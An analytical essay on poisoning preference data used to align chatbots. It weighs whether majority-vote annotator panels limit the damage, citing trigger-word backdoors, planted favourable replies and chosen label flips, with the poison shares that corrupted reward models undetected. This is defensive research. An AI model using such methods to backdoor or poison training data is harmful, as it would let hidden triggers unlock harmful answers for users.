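In the *malicious noise* model, an attacker controls each example with probability η and can replace both the item and its label with anything. The attacker also knows the right rule, how the examples are drawn and how the learner works. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate of ε if

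η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this holds for any nontrivial set of possible rules, however many examples the learner sees.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 honest items contain the same question about household chemicals, so ε is 0.5%. An attacker adds 500 copies with the opposite label. Each label now appears 500 times, and the data would look the same if the attacker's label were the correct one, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it gets every item of that kind wrong. The attacker's share of the data is 500 / 100,500, which equals ε / (1 + ε). Ten times as much data with the same share of poison would produce the same tie.

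Solving for ε gives an error floor of η / (1 − η), where η is the share of examples the attacker controls. The floor is 11.1% when η is 10% and 2.9% when η is 2.8%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) likewise notes that many efficient learning methods can reach any accuracy under random noise, whereas in the adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on the error.

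A malicious annotator on a randomly drawn panel is much weaker than this attacker, because they can choose which items to lie about but not which lies are accepted, which depends on the draw. If attackers with 10% of the pool target all 500 chemical items, panels of three accept about 14 false labels and 486 correct ones. Within the topic, that looks more like random noise at a rate of 2.8% than like a tie, and a learner that generalises from similar questions should still follow the 486 correct labels.

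This protection is weaker if attackers can get onto the same panels, and it disappears if they can create items that nobody else labels.

### Rando and Tramèr's trigger word

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who adds a trigger word to some of the questions in Anthropic's harmlessness data and swaps the labels on those items, so that the more harmful answer counts as the better one.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to mislead the reward model. On test questions with the trigger, it scored the safer answer higher 44% of the time, down from 75%. On questions without the trigger, the reward models were as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

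The chatbot was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the trigger unlocked harmful answers only once they had poisoned about 5% of the data. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attack covered a single topic (murder), or if the last stage of training went through the questions twice. The single-topic version had little effect on other subjects. Rando and Tramèr suspected that the training tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate so much disagreement between annotators.

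Their attacker wrote the questions as well as labelling the answers. A panel that only votes on answers takes away the attacker's control of the labels but leaves the attacker's questions in the data.

The half that voting fixes, the labels, is probably the more important one for this attack. In the experiment, every question with the trigger had a false label. If panels of three had labelled those 212 conversations, with attackers at 10% of the pool and honest annotators who never erred, only about six would have had false labels. The training data would then have contained little evidence that the trigger makes harmful answers better, though Rando and Tramèr didn't test such a mixture. An attacker who writes questions could still pick subjects on which honest annotators often go wrong.

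### When the attacker writes the answers

A vote may give no protection if the attacker supplies the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added preference pairs to two public data sets to make a chatbot mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood, in a favourable or unfavourable light. In most of the added pairs, the winning answer was a well-written reply that mentioned the company or group in that way.

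The added pairs amounted to 1% of one data set and about 5% of the other. Afterwards, the reward models preferred such replies 80–95% of the time over the answers people had originally chosen. In most of the experiments, one round of further training doubled how often the chatbot produced such replies.

Many of the labels on these pairs weren't clearly false. In the most common kind of pair, the planted reply was compared with an answer that people had already rejected. On one of the data sets, even a reward model trained on clean data scored the planted reply higher about 80% of the time. An honest panel might well have agreed, and its majority vote would then have approved the poison.

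### Flipping labels and nothing else

A panel is designed to stop an attacker who can only change labels. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how much it matters which labels are flipped. They ranked about 102,000 pairs of answers to safety-related questions by how strongly each pair seemed to teach a reward model to prefer safe answers. They then flipped either the labels of the top-ranked pairs or the same number at random, trained new reward models, and tested them on the safety questions in RewardBench.

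| Labels flipped | Smaller model, random | Smaller model, chosen | Larger model, random | Larger model, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 75.1% |

Flipping 5% of the labels at random hardly changed the safety score. Flipping about 510 deliberately chosen labels, a tenth as many, lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points. The model's score on ordinary chat questions stayed the same, so a developer who only checked general quality wouldn't have noticed.

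This attacker could rank the whole data set and flip any label, which no annotator can do. If attackers made up 10% of the annotator pool and panels had three members, targeting those 510 items would flip only about 14 labels. To get 510 false labels accepted, they would have to target about 18,000 items, most of them less influential. The models were also small (1 and 3 billion parameters), and Shi and colleagues tested the reward models without using them to train a chatbot.

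Flipped labels can change a chatbot too. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make answers longer. On two large data sets, this attack made answers 25% to 163% longer on average, depending on the model and the data. The researchers then used an optimisation method to look for a smaller set of flips with a similar effect. The method needed 8–13% fewer flips on the data set with 74,000 pairs and 20–30% fewer on the one with 161,000, although on the larger set the answers also lengthened less. It did not reduce the number of flips on a set of 3,820 pairs.

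The method works because a large data set contains many pairs with similar effects on training, so an attacker can produce the same result in several ways. A better attack may succeed with less poison, so the rate at which one attack succeeded is not a safe limit.

### How the pull of false labels adds up

The chatbots in that experiment were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a simplified version of DPO, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved that each flipped label shifts the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. An attacker who wants to produce a particular chatbot has to find flips whose shifts add up to the right total.

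If the strongest single flip has force *B*, the combined pull of *K* flips is at most

B · √[K + μK(K − 1)]

μ measures how closely the directions of any two flips can line up, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (parallel). When μ is 0, 100 flips pull at most ten times as hard as one. When μ is 1, they can pull 100 times as hard. This is another way to see why random mistakes do so little, since they pull in many directions and mostly cancel out.

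If the limit is below what the attacker needs, no attack with *K* flips can succeed. Yang and colleagues also prove that the minimum number of flips grows in proportion to the pull the attacker has to overcome. That pull is a sum over all the pairs in the data set, so doubling the honest data should roughly double the number of flips required.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analysed attackers who add their own pairs instead of flipping labels. Yang and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the number of added pairs grows linearly with the size of the original data set. Nika and colleagues conclude that when the attacker's target is far from the original model, DPO tends to stay closer to the original than training with a reward model does.

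Both analyses suggest that the share of poisoned items matters, not their number. But they cover simplified models, and the largest attack that Yang and colleagues ran on real preferences involved 401 pairs.

### Leak rates beside the thresholds

The next table compares the leak rates for a pool that is 10% attackers with the rates from Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The leak rates hold if honest annotators never make mistakes and attackers lie on every item.

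| Panel | Leak rate | False labels per 100,000 attacked items | Misleads the reward model (0.5%) | One-topic trigger reaches the chatbot (3%) | General trigger reaches the chatbot (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Three | 2.8% | 2,800 | yes | no | no |
| Five | 0.86% | 860 | yes | no | no |
| Seven | 0.27% | 270 | no | no | no |

On these figures, going from one annotator to three lowers the rate of leaked poison from well above the rate that corrupted a chatbot to just below it. Lowering it below the rate that misled a reward model requires a panel of seven.

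The comparison is too pessimistic in two respects. First, the thresholds are shares of the whole data set, while the leak rate is a share of the attacked items. To make 0.5% of 100,000 labels false, the attackers would have to lie on 5,000 items if each item had one annotator, about 18,000 with panels of three and about 58,000 with panels of five. Lying that often would also ruin their records. Second, the thresholds come from an attack in which every item with the trigger had a false label, and a panel would prevent that.

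It is far too optimistic in another respect, because honest annotators make mistakes. If they err 20% of the time, attackers who make up 10% of the pool add 8.7 percentage points of wrong labels to the items they attack with panels of three, and 6.8 with panels of seven, both above 5%. Rando and Tramèr added their poison to data that already contained honest mistakes, so comparing the added errors is fairer than comparing the total. The first table is closer to the truth for easy questions, such as the one about bleach.

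The margin for a panel of three is also small. The next table shows the attackers' share of the pool at which the leak rate reaches each threshold. As before, it assumes that honest annotators make no mistakes and attackers mislabel every item.

| Threshold | One annotator | Panel of three | Panel of five | Panel of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| 3% | 3% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 19.4% |
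| 5% | 5% | 13.5% | 18.9% | 22.5% |

If an attacker's share of the annotator pool grows from 10% to 13.5%, the share of labels that are poisoned after voting by panels of three rises to about 5%. Few developers could measure an attacker's share of the pool that precisely.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

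If the same were true of labels, voting would look like a much weaker defence. Even panels of seven let through about 270 false labels per 100,000 attacked items, and collecting more data wouldn't reduce the effect of those labels.

But a poisoned document is very different from a false label. The attacker wrote each poisoned document and could put both the trigger and the gibberish in it. A false label only swaps which of two existing answers counts as better. Correct labels on most of the other items on the same subject also contradict it, whereas nothing in the clean text contradicts a trigger that appears only in poisoned documents.

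Rando and Tramèr have some evidence that the share of poisoned examples matters for preference data. Training twice on data with 3% poison showed the chatbot more poisoned questions than training once on data with 5%, but the trigger worked less well. They didn't vary the size of the data set, though, so it remains open whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. It is sensible to worry about the number whenever an attacker can write the questions, since few clean examples will contain a rare trigger.

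### Training that withstands flipped labels

A developer can also try to limit the harm from false labels that survive the vote. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a method that does this without trying to identify which labels are false. Before training, it calculates how much effect flipping each pair's label would have. It then removes the *K* pairs with the greatest potential effect, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer expects. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

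The researchers tested the method on 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the resulting model's distance from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped the most influential pairs, removing those pairs cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version of the method cut it to 0.064. Against an attacker steering towards a particular model, the gains over a comparable standard method were only 9% and 5%.

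The guarantee fails if the developer sets *K* too low, but a high *K* discards good data. Majority voting helps the developer choose *K* because its leak rate gives an estimate of how many poisoned labels will get through. With 100,000 items, panels of three and attackers making up 10% of the annotator pool, a *K* slightly above 2,800 would be enough, as long as honest annotators rarely err.

At that level, the method may do more harm than the attack, because it discards data and is combined with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. With that penalty, both versions beat ordinary DPO when attackers had flipped a larger share of the labels, 20–30%. The pairs with the greatest potential effect are those with the most dissimilar answers, which may include the clearest safety comparisons, so removing them could partly achieve what a blocker wants. The method therefore looks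 more useful to a developer who has no panels, or who fears that attackers hold a large part of the pool.

Shi and colleagues also used their ranking to clean data. Removing the 4% of pairs that seemed least useful for teaching safety raised the smaller reward model's safety score from 92.3% to 94.2%, while removing a random 4% raised it to 93.0%. They tested this on ordinary noisy data, with no attacker trying to evade the filter.

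Another precaution is to train the reward model and the chatbot on different data. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that this made their attack less effective, while attempts to detect the poisoned pairs didn't work. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer uses the same questions to train both.

### Three votes on one item, or one vote on each of three?

Panels use up votes that could have labelled new items. Whether this is worthwhile was an open question long before poisoned chatbots became a concern. For honest mistakes, the answer depends on how noisy the labels are and how much a new item costs.

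Ipeirotis and colleagues compared getting extra votes on existing items with labelling new ones, using decision trees, a simple kind of model, and simulated annotators on eight data sets. On a data set about mushrooms, with annotators who were right 60% of the time and 100 items to start with, extra votes improved the model more than new items did. With annotators who were right 80% of the time and 50 items to start with, new items improved it more, because the original 50 soon had near-perfect labels but were too few to learn from.

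Repeated votes compared more favourably once the price of a new item was counted. When an item cost as much as three votes and annotators were right 60% of the time, five votes per item beat a single vote on seven of the eight data sets and tied on the other.

They also tried sending extra votes to the items whose existing votes were most evenly split, much as a re-queue rule does. This helped at first but in the long run did worse than giving every item the same number of votes. It gave many votes to a small group of disputed items and never went back to those on which the first few annotators had agreed on the wrong label. A method that estimated how likely each majority was to be wrong did much better.

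Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar argued in 2018 that if annotators are accurate enough, it is better to label many items once than fewer items several times.

The rough rule for random noise leads to the same conclusion. If honest annotators err 20% of the time, a majority of three errs 10.4% of the time. The rule weights each item by (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate of its label, so three items with single labels are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 and one item with a majority label is worth 0.63. If new items are free, single labels are the better choice at every error rate. If each new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a vote, the panel is better value. This break-even price falls to 0.7 votes when annotators err 40% of the time and rises to 4.1 when they err 10% of the time. Ipeirotis and colleagues' decision trees did better with repeated votes than this rule predicts, perhaps because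 individual wrong labels easily distort such models.

A computer can easily generate new pairs of answers for preference data, so labelling each pair once is reasonable if honest error is the only problem. That may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic chose single labels.

Deliberate errors change the calculation because labelling more items doesn't lower the attackers' share of the labels. With 30,000 votes, a developer can label 30,000 items once or 10,000 items three times. If attackers control 10% of the pool and always lie, and honest annotators never err, the first plan lets in 3,000 false labels and the second 280. If those false labels behaved like random noise, the first plan would still be better because it also yields 27,000 correct labels. In the worst case that Kearns and Li describe, the first plan leaves a minimum error of about 11%, however many items the developer adds, and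 the second lowers that minimum to about 3%.

Real attackers fall somewhere between these two cases, because they can't flip any label they like but can save their lies for the items that matter most. When an item has only one annotator, a lie always gets through. Single labels are also riskier than panels if the number of false labels matters more than their share, because the same budget lets in more than ten times as many.

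A developer can use larger panels for the topics attackers are most likely to target. Suppose 500 of 100,000 items concern dangerous household chemicals. Giving those items panels of seven and everything else a single vote takes 103,000 votes, 3% more than one vote per item. If honest annotators make no mistakes and attackers make up 10% of the pool, the expected number of false labels on the topic falls from 50 to between one and two. However, the developer has to guess the attackers' topic in advance, and a trigger word that works on any subject would get around this defence unless someone other than the question's author labels the answers.
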